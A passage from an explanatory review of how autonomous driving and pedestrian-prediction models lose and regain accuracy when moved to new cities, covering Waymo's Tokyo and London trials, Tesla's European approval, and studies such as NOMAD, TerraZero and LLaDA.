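Fang and colleagues' method, called test-time adaptation, needs no labels and no advance recordings from the new city. After each new set of images, the system compares the car's position with the position it had planned. It then adjusts a small fraction of its settings to shrink that difference and to recognize objects more confidently. In SparseDrive, it adjusts 7,680 of the 86 million settings, and each adjustment takes about 18 milliseconds.

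Two safeguards keep the system from drifting. The adjusted settings must stay close to a running average of their recent values, and the system discards any adjustment that does not improve its previous plan. Everything resets with each new scene, so the system doesn't build up lasting knowledge of Singapore.

In the recordings, the car's actual position comes from a skilled local driver, so the system can learn from local driving at every step. An automated vehicle mostly goes where its own system sends it. If the system wrongly plans to wait at a crossing, the car will wait, and comparing the plan with the car's actual position will reveal no error. Fang and colleagues did test the method with the system in control, on ten simulated routes, and all five systems they tried achieved better driving scores. But those tests added noise to the images and didn't involve a new city.

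The method also depends on knowing the car's position and heading accurately. In a test on another system, UniAD, adaptation stopped reducing the distance error when the car's satellite-based position was off by about 4 m and its heading by about 10 degrees.

### How Waymo prepared for Tokyo and London

Operators of driverless taxis don't rely on zero-shot transfer. Waymo, for example, began in both Tokyo and London with people driving its cars manually.

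Waymo's partner in Tokyo is the taxi company Nihon Kotsu. According to The Robot Report, Nihon Kotsu's drivers were to map seven central wards before the system adapted to left-hand traffic and local driving. Trials on public roads began in April 2025. News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027* reports that the cars still had Nihon Kotsu drivers on board in September 2026. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* describes plans for a first driverless service in 2027, if the authorities approve, growing to about 100 cars. The move from first trials to first driverless rides will therefore have taken at least 20 months.

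Ichiro Kawanabe, a director of Nihon Kotsu, told Just Auto that these drives supply the data needed to adapt Waymo's system to the city. Japanese drivers have been stopping for pedestrians more often each year, so the earliest recordings could understate how often drivers will stop when the service opens. The recordings come from professional taxi drivers, whose own driving may not be typical of Tokyo.

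Waymo has moved faster in London. It began manual driving there in December 2025 and supervised autonomous driving within months, according to Just Auto. Waymo says that trained local staff drove tens of thousands of miles, and that its engineers used this driving to build a simulated London and train the system there. That distance is less than 0.1% of the 170 million miles its cars had driven in the United States without a human driver. Waymo has not said how much worse the system would have done without the London miles.

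Waymo and Toyota will start testing an automated version of Toyota's bZ4X in Japan in 2027, according to *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan* (Moon, 2026). If that car drives differently from Waymo's cars in the United States, either the vehicle or the country could be the cause.

Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service. Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) describes a driver sitting with hands ready to intervene. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, gives a legal reason for this. Wayve's cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver, so the driver's presence is not necessarily a sign that the system can't yet cope with London. Britain opened a permit route for driverless services in May 2026, but this service did not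 use it.

### Unfamiliar rules

The best-documented problem with a driving system in a new region concerns speed limits. Tesla sells a system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. It was called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, called on European governments to reject a function that lets the car exceed the speed limit.

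In November, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce how far FSD can exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Where the limit is 50 km/h, this lowers FSD's top speed from 75 to 55 km/h.

Speed also affects what pedestrians can safely do. A car 100 m away arrives in 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h but in 4.8 seconds at 75 km/h. A pedestrian who judged the distance correctly but assumed the car was going 50 km/h would have 2.4 seconds less than expected, which is more than the whole safety margin of pedestrians in the invented City B. Tesla could fix this without observing Dutch pedestrians, because the car's speed margin is a setting the company chose.

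Waymo's product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, told Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that emergency vehicles' sirens and light patterns also differ between cities, and that a flashing or steady light can mean different things. Waymo trains its cars to recognize police officers and hand gestures, and works with local emergency services months before a launch. If a car can't determine whether the person waving it through a red light is authorized to do so, it can request help from a remote operator.

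Asking a person elsewhere for help works when the car can safely stand still, but it is less useful for predicting what pedestrians will do. A car traveling at 30 km/h reaches a crossing 30 m away in 3.6 seconds, which leaves little time for that person to look at the scene and answer.

### Unfamiliar roads

CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* names London's dense layout and many roundabouts as the challenge for Wayve's cars. The only specific complaint in Koopman's account came from residents of Shoreditch, in east London, who objected that Waymo's cars kept reversing down a narrow residential road during tests at night.

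Panigrahi said that the cars were there to collect data, that few paying passengers would ever call one to that street, and that Waymo now had enough data and was avoiding it. The complaint shows that testing can annoy residents, but not that the system misread the road. Waymo's decision to avoid the street also doesn't show that the system can handle driving there.

### Misjudged people

Zebra crossings are the clearest case in London where a car has to predict what people will do. Eastern Eye reports that Waymo spent two months driving manually, partly to learn about these crossings. It also reports that they typically rely on eye contact between driver and pedestrian rather than on traffic lights. A system trained on signals and American crosswalks could miss this kind of convention.

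Manual driving can capture only part of that convention. When a trained specialist drives up to a zebra crossing, the pedestrian looks at the specialist and decides whether to step out. If the driver's seat is empty, the same pedestrian may wait longer or watch the car's speed instead. A forecaster trained on the manual drives would then have to predict a kind of encounter missing from its training data, even in the city where that data was collected.

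Neither Koopman's account of London nor Waymo's announcement about Tokyo describes a case in which the system misjudged a local pedestrian or driver. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because they are harder to notice than other problems. A car that reverses down the same street every night bothers the neighbors, and a speed limit is easy to check against a speedometer. But a reporter couldn't see that a supervisor braked because the car had misread a pedestrian, and a car that is too timid for local traffic just seems slow. In Singapore, a system from another city had its highest collision rate in scenes where people interacted closely, which suggests that these errors do occur.

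### What regulators ask for

The rules in these disputes cover speed and supervision more than the prediction of local behavior. In London, a new service needs Transport for London's approval as well as a national permit. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) lists criteria for consent, including road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and how the vehicles interact with emergency services. Misjudging what Londoners will do at a zebra crossing would presumably come under road danger, but it is not a separate criterion.

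In the European Union, approval in one country can lead to approval in others. The Netherlands approved Tesla's system first, and seven other countries, including Belgium, Denmark and the Czech Republic, had followed by October 2026, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). All 27 member states could vote on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). In April, ETSC warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that this could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe based on a single national approval.

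Yielding and merging habits may differ between European countries, so a driving system's good record on Dutch roads would be incomplete evidence of how well it would drive elsewhere in Europe. Regulators could ask for results from each country, with encounters at crossings and junctions counted separately.

Outsiders can't easily check the evidence behind the Dutch approval. Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). Reuters investigated and found that the safety evidence was thinner than Tesla claims. The full article, republished by Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), describes the company's pressure campaign to win approval.

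### What company statements can establish

Operators' statements are good evidence of basic facts about a trial, such as when it began, who sat in the car and roughly how far it drove, but poor evidence of how well the system transferred. Waymo writes that its cars have "learned the streets like a local" in Tokyo, but doesn't report how many errors they made or how often the supervisors took over. In the same announcement, Waymo's co-chief executive claims that the company is over 15 times safer than human drivers. That figure can't describe Tokyo, because Waymo's commercial driverless service runs only in American cities.

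Panigrahi also told Koopman that Waymo's models improve as their training data becomes more diverse. This fits the finding that pooling data from several places usually helps forecasting models. But nobody outside the company can tell how much the London data contributed, because they don't have scores for a model trained with it and one trained without it.

Operators already have the data to estimate how much performance a driving system loses when it moves to a new city. Waymo, for example, could publish how often supervisors took over per thousand miles in Tokyo and at the same stage in an American city. Comparing the two rates would give a rough measure of the loss if supervisors in both cities had the same instructions about when to intervene. Otherwise, a cautious Tokyo taxi driver might take over in situations that an American specialist would let pass. Sorting the interventions by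 whether they were caused by traffic rules, roads or people's behavior would then show whether the system needed a changed setting, a better map or more data on how people in Tokyo behave.

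## How much of the loss comes from people behaving differently?

No published test reliably shows how much of the loss comes from people behaving differently. When a model moves from Boston to Singapore, the people, the roads, the traffic and sometimes the data format all change, and any of these can make it less accurate. In the most detailed test of a driving policy, performance clearly dropped even though none of the other moving vehicles drove the way people in Singapore do.

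### What else changes with the city?

Some of the differences between datasets come from how the data were collected and labeled rather than from how people behave. Switching between JAAD and PIE, for example, changes the cameras, the labels and the choice of pedestrians as well as the city.

Maps vary in quality too. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) tested driving policies on converted maps of several cities. In Boston and Pittsburgh, the scoring program counted even recorded human drivers as off the road several times as often as elsewhere, because of how the road edges were drawn on the maps. A policy that drove exactly like a local would therefore lose points there. The researchers attribute low realism scores in both cities to the maps, although Pittsburgh had the highest average of the cities tested.

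Other differences between cities are physical, such as lane width, junction layout, the side of the road people drive on, and the amount of traffic. The density figures in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) average about 0.81 vehicles per kilometer of lane in the Boston recordings and 0.45 in the Singapore ones. A policy trained only in Singapore would therefore get less practice with other vehicles, even if drivers in both cities behaved identically.

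### A sideways path in Miami

The format of the data can produce a larger error than any plausible difference in behavior. In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to plan a car's path for the next three seconds. They first trained one planner on the nuScenes dataset, where the second coordinate (y) measures distance forward, then tested it on a Miami street from the Argoverse 2 dataset, where the first coordinate (x) does.

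The recorded driver went about 27 m straight ahead. The planner still used the nuScenes convention, so its path ended about 15 m to the side, and its final error was 31.1 m.

After further training on recordings from Pittsburgh, with no data from Miami, the predicted path pointed forward again and the error fell to 7.3 m. So neither Miami's drivers nor its roads caused the original error, though Cui and colleagues present it as an illustration of cross-city shift.

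The researchers picked this extreme scene from 50 candidates because the original planner did so much worse there than their own method. The original planner's average final error over all the Miami scenes was 8.65 m. The researchers don't report how many other scenes had the same fault, but a few would be enough to distort the average. If one scene in ten had an error of 31 m, those scenes alone would contribute 3.1 m to the average.

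### NOMAD: a Boston policy on Singapore's map

NOMAD, a method from Wang and colleagues, adapts a driving policy to a new city without any examples of how people there drive. Testing it can therefore show how much of the loss a developer can remove without learning from local drivers.

The researchers first trained a policy to imitate human drivers in 3,200 nine-second scenes from Boston. Ten times a second, the policy receives data on the vehicle's speed and goal, nearby vehicles, and the surrounding lanes and road edges. It outputs a small change in the vehicle's position and heading. A drive counts as a success if the vehicle gets within 2 m of its goal before the nine seconds are up. The policy succeeded 42% of the time in Singapore with no further training.

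NOMAD then retrains this policy in a simulation built from Singapore's map. A simple program places vehicles in the lanes at plausible speeds and gives each one a goal farther along the road. Every moving vehicle runs a copy of the same policy, an arrangement called self-play. A vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.

A policy trained on these points alone can reach its goals while driving in ways no person would. NOMAD therefore adds a penalty for departing from the Boston policy. In simplified form, training maximizes:

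reward − 0.08 × KL(Boston policy ‖ new policy)

The KL divergence is large when the new policy rarely takes actions that are likely under the Boston policy. Suppose the Boston policy would steer right 90% of the time and left 10%. A new policy with the same probabilities has no penalty. One that reverses them has a divergence of 1.76 and a penalty of 0.14. Training can thus remove a Boston habit that keeps causing crashes, while the penalty discourages other changes.

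The policy never trained on the paths of Singapore drivers, but the simulation did use some statistics from recordings there. Wang and colleagues estimated traffic density from the recordings and, because the map had no speed limits, substituted the highest starting speed recorded on each stretch of road.

The table shows how several policies performed in Singapore. Realism runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well recorded local driving fits the range of motion a policy produces. NOMAD's figures are ranges because the researchers kept several versions, some better at reaching goals and others more realistic.

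| Policy | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 19% | 0.61 |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.68 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87% to 94% | 0.76 to 0.77 |
| Recorded drivers' motion, rounded to the policy's steps | 88% | 0.81 |

NOMAD's policy can move only in fixed steps. When the researchers rounded the human drivers' motion to those steps, 12% of the drives missed their goals (last row), so a success rate above 88% doesn't mean that NOMAD drives better than people.

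### Most of the failures are not a transfer loss

A policy that learned by imitating Singapore's own drivers succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 42% for the policy trained in Boston, so training in Boston accounts for about 13 percentage points of failure. The other 45 points would remain even with local training. The rise from 42% to about 90% therefore overstates the transfer problem.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weak local result to the small amount of training data. Imitation is also known to compound errors. A slight drift takes the vehicle to a position where no human driver in the recordings was, so the policy has no example to follow and the next error is larger. Self-play fixes much of this because the vehicles practice recovering from their own mistakes.

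The loss was larger in Boston, where a policy trained on Boston drivers succeeded 56% of the time and one trained on Singapore drivers succeeded 37% of the time, a difference of 19 points.

Driving on the other side of the road seems to explain little of either penalty. When Wang and colleagues flipped Singapore's map so that traffic kept right, the Boston policy's success rose by 1.7 points, about an eighth of the 13-point penalty. Flipping Boston's map for the Singapore policy added 1.5 points.

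The next table divides the failures by cause, as percentages of all drives.

| What happened | Boston to Singapore, zero-shot | Boston to Singapore, NOMAD | Singapore to Boston, zero-shot | Singapore to Boston, NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the road only | 33.3% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 1.3% |
| Collided only | 1.2% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| Left the road and collided | 2.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| Ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
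| All failures | 57.7% | 7.7% | 63.3% | 13.6% |

In Singapore, 57.7% of drives failed. Leaving the road accounted for 36.0% of all drives, and collisions for only 3.9%. In one example, two vehicles drifted off the road because its lanes were narrower than the Boston lanes the policy was trained on, which knowledge of local drivers would not have prevented.

Collisions were more common in the move to Boston, at 11.2 points. That could mean the Singapore policy was worse at dealing with other road users, but Boston's heavier traffic would also lead to more collisions.

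The breakdown covers every failure, including those that a local policy would also have had. Wang and colleagues give no such breakdown for the local policy, so we can't tell how many of the 13 points come from leaving the road. The collision figures also understate crashes, because the simulator lets a vehicle carry on after hitting another car and counts the run as a success if the vehicle reaches its goal.

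### Why the test could not reveal misjudged drivers

In the main test, as in training, every moving vehicle ran the same policy. If the Boston policy relied on others giving way as often as people do in Boston, the test might not have exposed this, because the other vehicles ran that policy too. The simulation included no real Singapore drivers, who might have acted in ways the policy was not trained to handle.

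In one crash in the move to Boston, a vehicle entered an intersection without yielding and hit another. Both vehicles were running the policy trained in Singapore, so the crash was not a clash between Singapore and Boston habits, even though it looks like one.

The Singapore test scenes also had little traffic to misjudge. The median scene had three vehicles, typically about 27 m from their nearest neighbors, and the median share of vehicles that were moving was only half. Wu and colleagues list GPUDrive, the simulator that NOMAD uses, as modeling vehicles but no pedestrians or traffic signals, so it could not have shown an error about whether a driver or a pedestrian goes first at a crosswalk.

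Local habits might still have affected how many drives ran out of time. If each goal is the place a Singapore driver had reached by the end of the recording, a policy that learned to drive more slowly would often arrive too late.

Wang and colleagues also ran the test with the other vehicles following the recorded paths of human drivers. NOMAD succeeded less often than in self-play, but still far more often than the original Boston policy. They suggest that some merges fail because they depend on the other driver making room. Recorded vehicles can't react, so the drop in success reflects both local driving habits and the lack of any response.

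The researchers also ran independently trained copies of NOMAD together, and success hardly changed. This suggests that self-play didn't lead the vehicles to develop conventions that work only with their own copies. It doesn't show how NOMAD would do with unfamiliar drivers, because all the copies started from the same kind of Boston policy and practiced on the same map.

A policy that first imitated Singapore drivers and then trained through self-play in Singapore gives a better clue to the value of local driving data. It did only modestly better than NOMAD, and part of that advantage may come from using recorded scenes for self-play, which had more realistic starting positions than NOMAD's generated ones. So examples of local driving seem to add little once a policy can train on the local map, at least in a test where local drivers can't respond.

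During training, NOMAD got better at staying on Singapore's roads but worse at matching how drivers there accelerate and brake. The part of its realism score that covers staying on the road rose from about 0.55 to more than 0.87, while the part that covers speed and acceleration fell from about 0.51 to 0.42. The part that covers interaction with other vehicles stayed roughly level.

### A policy that kept left without having practiced it

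Wang and colleagues' examples include several head-on collisions caused by driving on the wrong side. In one, two vehicles running the Boston policy approached each other on a Singapore street, both drifted to their right, and collided after 3.3 seconds. TerraZero seems to contradict this, because its policies drove well in Singapore after training only on maps where traffic keeps right.

Wu and colleagues trained these policies from scratch by self-play, without imitating anyone. To vary the traffic, they changed the vehicles' size, handling and rewards between simulated drives, and added programmed drivers that could be cautious or assertive. In Singapore, a policy trained only on maps of US cities had a realism score of 0.747, one whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748, and one trained only on Waymo's US maps scored 0.753. Each score comes from about 100 scenes, so these differences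 are too small to be meaningful.

The two studies' results are compatible because the policies learned in different ways. In Boston, a driver who keeps right is also following the direction of the lane. A policy that imitates Boston drivers can learn either rule, but only following the lane's direction works in Singapore. TerraZero's policies did not learn by copying human drivers, and they lost points for driving against the direction of their lane. The map stores that direction for every lane, so a policy that follows it will keep left in Singapore.

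The penalty may be only part of the explanation, since a policy that always kept right would rarely have incurred it on American maps. Wu and colleagues credit both varied training and rewards for progress along the road. Self-play alone doesn't seem to be enough. When Wang and colleagues trained their Boston policy further by self-play in Boston, its success in Singapore improved but leveled off well below NOMAD's.

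Moving from Boston, where people drive on the right, to Singapore, where they drive on the left, causes concept shift if the model has learned to keep right, because the correct response to the same street changes. It doesn't if the model has learned to follow the lane's direction, because then only the situation changes.

TerraZero does not show that drivers in Singapore behave like drivers in the United States, because none of its policies learned from human drivers in either place. The equal scores show only that training on Singapore's maps didn't improve the results. In the safety tests, the other vehicles replayed recorded paths and couldn't react.

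The realism score can also miss large departures from what people do. On Waymo's recordings, CAT-K, a model trained on human driving, scored 0.766, not far above TerraZero's 0.740. But the closest of CAT-K's simulated paths were on average 1.47 m from the real one, compared with 6.07 m for TerraZero. Some of that distance may come from vehicles heading for different destinations, but a score that changes so little would be poor at detecting differences in local habits.

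### A test that would isolate behavior

To find out how much accuracy a forecaster loses because people behave differently, researchers would have to keep everything else the same. They could film crossings in two cities with identical cameras at the same height and have one team label all the footage. They would pair each street with one in the other city that has the same width, number of lanes, speed limit and type of crossing, and compare only encounters with similar gaps, vehicle speeds and light.

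They would then train one forecaster on encounters from each city, using the same design and the same number of encounters. Both forecasters would predict the same new encounters in the target city, involving people who appear in neither training set. The loss is the difference between the two forecasters' scores.

A suitable score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, counting 1 if the pedestrian crossed and 0 if not. If the local forecaster has learned the true probability p_B, and the transferred one predicts p_A, the transferred forecaster's average error is larger by:

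extra error = (p_A − p_B)²

In the invented Cities A and B, 68% and 18% of pedestrians take a six-second gap, so the extra error is the squared difference, 0.50², or 0.25. For a three-second gap, the extra error is less than 0.001. The sample therefore needs plenty of gaps that some people take and others refuse, but it doesn't have to be huge. If the true shares were 68% and 58%, about 400 encounters would put the extra error two standard errors above zero.

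No two streets match perfectly, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with two matched streets in the same city. The loss between those streets would measure the effect of the remaining differences, and only loss beyond that amount would count as a difference between the cities. This control matters because districts within a city can differ a great deal, as they did for the Boston-trained system in Singapore.

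A driving policy needs a different test, since other drivers have to react to it. Researchers could run a Boston policy and a Singapore policy on the same map, first among simulated Boston drivers and then among simulated Singapore drivers. Suppose the Singapore policy's success rate is 4 percentage points higher than the Boston policy's among Boston drivers and 10 points higher among Singapore drivers. The map is the same, so the additional 6 points come from how well each policy deals with the local drivers.

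The simulated drivers would have to behave like real ones, and imitation on the scale of Wang and colleagues' study isn't good enough for that. A simulated Singapore driver that reaches its goal only 55% of the time would make mistakes that no real driver makes.

### Which studies come closest?

The table compares five studies with these requirements.

| Study | Same sensors and labels | Matched roads | Responses of two populations | Local baseline |
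|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gesnouin and colleagues, JAAD and PIE | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, Boston and Singapore | Yes | No | No, in the main test | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues, US cities and Singapore | Yes | No | No | Partly: local maps but no local driving |
| Cui and colleagues, Boston and Singapore | Yes | Partly | Yes, as recorded paths | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, Germany and Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

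Cui and colleagues partly matched scenes from Singapore and Boston. For each Singapore scene, they found the Boston scene with the most similar speed, distance to the car ahead and speed of that car. They describe each pair as the same driving situation in two cities, but these three measures don't account for lane width, junctions or pedestrians.

Their measure of the gap between cities is also unsuitable for studying behavior. It is the distance between the path a planner predicts in Boston and the path it predicts in the matching Singapore scene, so a planner gets a perfect score only by predicting the same path in both. If Singapore drivers brake earlier in that situation, a planner that predicts this correctly gets a worse score than one that predicts the same braking in both cities.

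For one pair of scenes, the researchers compared the predictions with what the drivers did. Both showed three-lane roads through office parks, with the car traveling at 7 to 8 m/s. The planner trained in Boston had a final error of 0.90 m in Boston and 4.18 m in Singapore. This is closer to the right comparison, but it is a single pair, and without a planner trained in Singapore we can't tell whether the Singapore scene was simply harder.

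Of these tests, only Zhang and colleagues' virtual street experiment in Saarbrücken and Tokyo meets all four requirements. The loss ranged from almost nothing for accepted gaps to 41% for the paths of pedestrians in Japan. Participants in both cities faced the same simulated cars, so the range excludes any loss caused by differences between German and Japanese drivers.

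## Can a model be adapted to a new place, and how much local data does it need?

Developers can adapt a model to a new place with very little local data. Published methods use only a driver's handbook, 20 local map scenes or two seconds of nearby traffic. Most improve some score in the new place, but few of the tests check whether the model has learned how people there behave. The local information the model received determines whether it could have learned this.

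### Written rules

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced LLaDA in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*. This early system revises a driving plan using only the local driver's handbook. It takes written descriptions of the original plan, the scene and anything unexpected. GPT-4 picks out one or two keywords, the system finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 rewrites the plan to fit. For example, if a car in New York City plans to turn right at a red light, as it would in California, and another driver honks, LLaDA finds the city's rule against turning right on red and changes the plan.

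Li and colleagues combined LLaDA with a planner they had trained on the Singapore part of nuScenes, and tested it on the Boston part. With LLaDA, the planner's average distance from the human driver's path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 m, and its collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. If Boston makes up 56% of the roughly 6,000 test moments, the lower rate means about one fewer collision at two seconds ahead and one fewer at three. LLaDA also made no dangerous suggestions in 200 further examples, but these covered stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and people crossing the street, where the right response is much the same everywhere. The researchers considered LLaDA too slow to use while the car is driving itself.

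*Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a later system that looks up regional traffic documents and uses a language model to check each maneuver against them. The system can cite the rule behind a decision, but it is slow, and the language model sometimes generates false information.

More recent work tests models on local traffic rules. *DriveCombo* (2026), a set of traffic-rule questions, names the country in every question. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) leaves the country out, so a model has to infer it from road signs, license plates and other clues. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions use images from China, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom, India and the United States. On questions about what a scene contains, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, got 97% right for the United States and 16%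 for Japan. With the relevant rule in the prompt, it got 82% right for Japan. Ma and colleagues explain that such models often detect the inverted triangle of a Japanese stop sign but don't connect it with the rule.

Another model, InternVL3-8B, scored 65% with the rule but no image, and 61% with the image but no rule. But on planning questions about India, four of the seven models did worse with the correct rule than with no rule, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 76% to 54%. A rule that didn't match the scene lowered scores noticeably, so a car near a border could do worse with the wrong handbook than with none.

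Ma and colleagues also trained models to answer questions without the handbook. Their method, DriveOPD, gives the local rules to one copy of a model and trains a second copy, which doesn't have them, toward the first copy's answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score rose from 57.9% to 75.7%, and InternVL3-8B's from 61.0% to 77.3%. The training covered the same six countries as the test, so the result doesn't show how the models would do in other countries. The questions also don't test whether a model can drive.

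No handbook records how often people obey traffic rules, so a model based only on those rules would have missed the rise in the share of Japanese drivers who stop at crosswalks.

### Choosing among models from other places

A developer with models for several places could use whichever one suits the new place best. In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a diffusion planner, which refines random noise step by step into a path. They kept most of the planner fixed and added adapters, small sets of extra weights. One adapter was shared, and four others, called experts, each specialized in one site, such as suburban Kashiwa or Nagoya University's campus. The new places were a research campus, a suburban district and an open park, all in Aichi Prefecture, Japan.

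The researchers measured lateral offset, which is how far a planned path moves sideways from the line of its starting lane within eight seconds. This doesn't measure error, because the planned path isn't compared with a human driver's. For example, a car that correctly turns a corner and drives 15 m down the side street has an offset of 15 m.

Always using the Nagoya expert gave an average offset of 13.7 m. The researchers tried eight ways of choosing an expert for each scene, and none did better. Even using the best expert for every scene would have reduced the offset by only 0.9 m. Distance was also a poor predictor of which expert would do best. In a suburb next to Kashiwa, the Kashiwa expert's offset was 1.4 m larger than the Nagoya expert's.

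In another test, the researchers took a version of the planner already trained on the nuPlan dataset and fine-tuned it on three of the dataset's four cities, leaving out each city in turn. The table shows the lateral offset in each city. The last column gives the range for the versions whose fine-tuning included that city.

| Tested in | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on the other three cities | Fine-tuned on this city and two others |
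|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.17 m | 1.63 m | 1.71 m |
| Pittsburgh | 4.51 m | 3.40 m | 3.15 to 3.49 m |
| Las Vegas | 1.86 m | 1.34 m | 1.25 to 1.42 m |
| Singapore | 8.64 m | 5.60 m | 5.10 to 5.61 m |

Singapore's lateral offset fell by 35% without Singapore data in the fine-tuning, even though traffic keeps left there and right in the other three cities. The result was almost the same when the fine-tuning included Singapore. Either the planner needed no examples from Singapore, or lateral offset doesn't capture what is particular about driving there. The planner's initial training on nuPlan may also have included Singapore.

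In a simulator where other vehicles react, the fine-tuned versions of the planner scored lower than the original in all four cities. In Singapore, the overall score fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and the score for staying on the drivable area fell from 0.97 to 0.76. A drop in lateral offset is therefore weak evidence that the planner had adapted to the city.

### Twenty local scenes

In Aichi, fine-tuning on a few local scenes helped far more than choosing among experts. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues fine-tuned all the adapters on 20 scenes from the suburban district mixed with 200 from the original sites, which took about five minutes on one consumer graphics card. On test scenes from all three new places, the average offset was 6.9 m, compared with 12.4 m for the Nagoya expert.

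Results with fewer scenes were erratic. Over three training runs with 5 scenes, the offset averaged 9.8 m, with a standard deviation of 5.1 m. With 20 scenes, it averaged 6.2 m, with a standard deviation of 1.2 m. Using 40 scenes lowered the average by only another 0.5 m.

These local scenes contained no recorded human driving and no other road users. The planner learned from a reward, calculated from maps and routes, for making progress, following the route, and driving smoothly and safely. It could learn the shape of local roads, but nothing about how local people behave. NOMAD, the map-based self-play method, has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map alone doesn't capture local driving culture and social conventions.

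A planner can also achieve a low offset without driving usefully. One method, which adjusts the planner during use to make its outputs more consistent, reduced the offset to 3.4 m by planning much the same path in every scene. Another kept its offset low by moving only 12 m in eight seconds.

### Twelve local weights

To learn how local people drive, a model needs examples of their driving, though perhaps not many. In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) split driving behavior into a part that drivers everywhere share and a part that varies by place. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what drivers value from what they do.

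In this method, a neural network takes in a car's recent speed, acceleration and time to collision with the vehicles around it. It describes each possible action with 12 numbers, Ψ₁ to Ψ₁₂, and 12 local weights determine how much each number counts:

value of an action = w₁Ψ₁ + w₂Ψ₂ + … + w₁₂Ψ₁₂

Suppose each action had only two numbers, one for progress and one for closeness to the car ahead. Accelerating scores 5 and −4, and holding speed scores 3 and −1. If both weights are 1, accelerating totals 1 and holding speed totals 2, so the driver holds speed. Where drivers mind closeness half as much, its weight is 0.5 and the totals become 3 and 2.5, so the driver accelerates. The network learns the real numbers from data, so they have no such labels.

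Lu and colleagues trained the network on German highway recordings with all 12 weights set to 1. They then froze the network and refitted only those weights, using 1.33% of the Chinese data or 2.2% of the American data. To test the model, they compared its times to collision with those in the local recordings.

| Model | Error in China | Error in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Germany, no refitting | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
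| Trained in Germany, weights refitted | 1.8 s | 0.4 s |
| Standard network, 30% of local data | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |
| Standard network, 80% of local data | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |

The refitted model did better than a standard network trained on far more local data. But the standard network had a different design and wasn't trained on German data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from splitting behavior into shared and local parts.

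New recordings often come from a new vehicle as well as a new place. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a paper on installing released driving models in real cars, separates adapting to the car's sensors from adapting to recorded driving. If the planner relies on detected objects, adapting to the sensors has to come first, because the planner can't learn to respond to a pedestrian the system doesn't detect.

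### Different drivers or different traffic?

In the highway recordings that Lu and colleagues used, speeds differ greatly between countries. Most German cars traveled at 15 to 45 m/s (54 to 162 km/h), while most Chinese and American cars traveled at 0 to 25 m/s (0 to 90 km/h). The researchers present this as a difference between driving cultures.

Congestion is a more likely explanation for the speeds. The researchers sorted drivers into three equal groups by speed and acceleration, and called the lowest group conservative. This group averaged 2.3 m/s (about 8 km/h) in the Chinese data and 3.1 m/s (about 11 km/h) in the American data. People who drive that slowly on a highway are almost certainly stuck in traffic. The paper that introduced the Chinese dataset is about congestion and systems for driving in traffic jams. Westny and colleagues also grouped a Chinese highway dataset with data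 from Californian freeways rather than German highways.

The German model's results are consistent with this. Without refitting, the model matched the average speeds of the three Chinese groups to within 0.3 m/s, about as well as the refitted version. The model takes the car's current speed as an input, so it could account for slower Chinese traffic without Chinese training data. Much of the difference between the countries was therefore covariate shift.

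Refitting did improve the times to collision. But weights fitted to a traffic jam may reflect the jam rather than Chinese drivers, and they could be wrong on an empty highway in China. Researchers could test this by refitting the weights on congested German traffic and checking whether the results are similar to the Chinese ones.

### Watching nearby traffic

AdaptiveDriver needs no advance recordings from the new city. Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving*, designed this planner to estimate how nearby drivers behave from the last two seconds of their motion. It describes them with five settings of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for how a driver follows the car ahead. When both cars travel at the same speed, the formula gives:

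desired gap = minimum gap + headway time × speed

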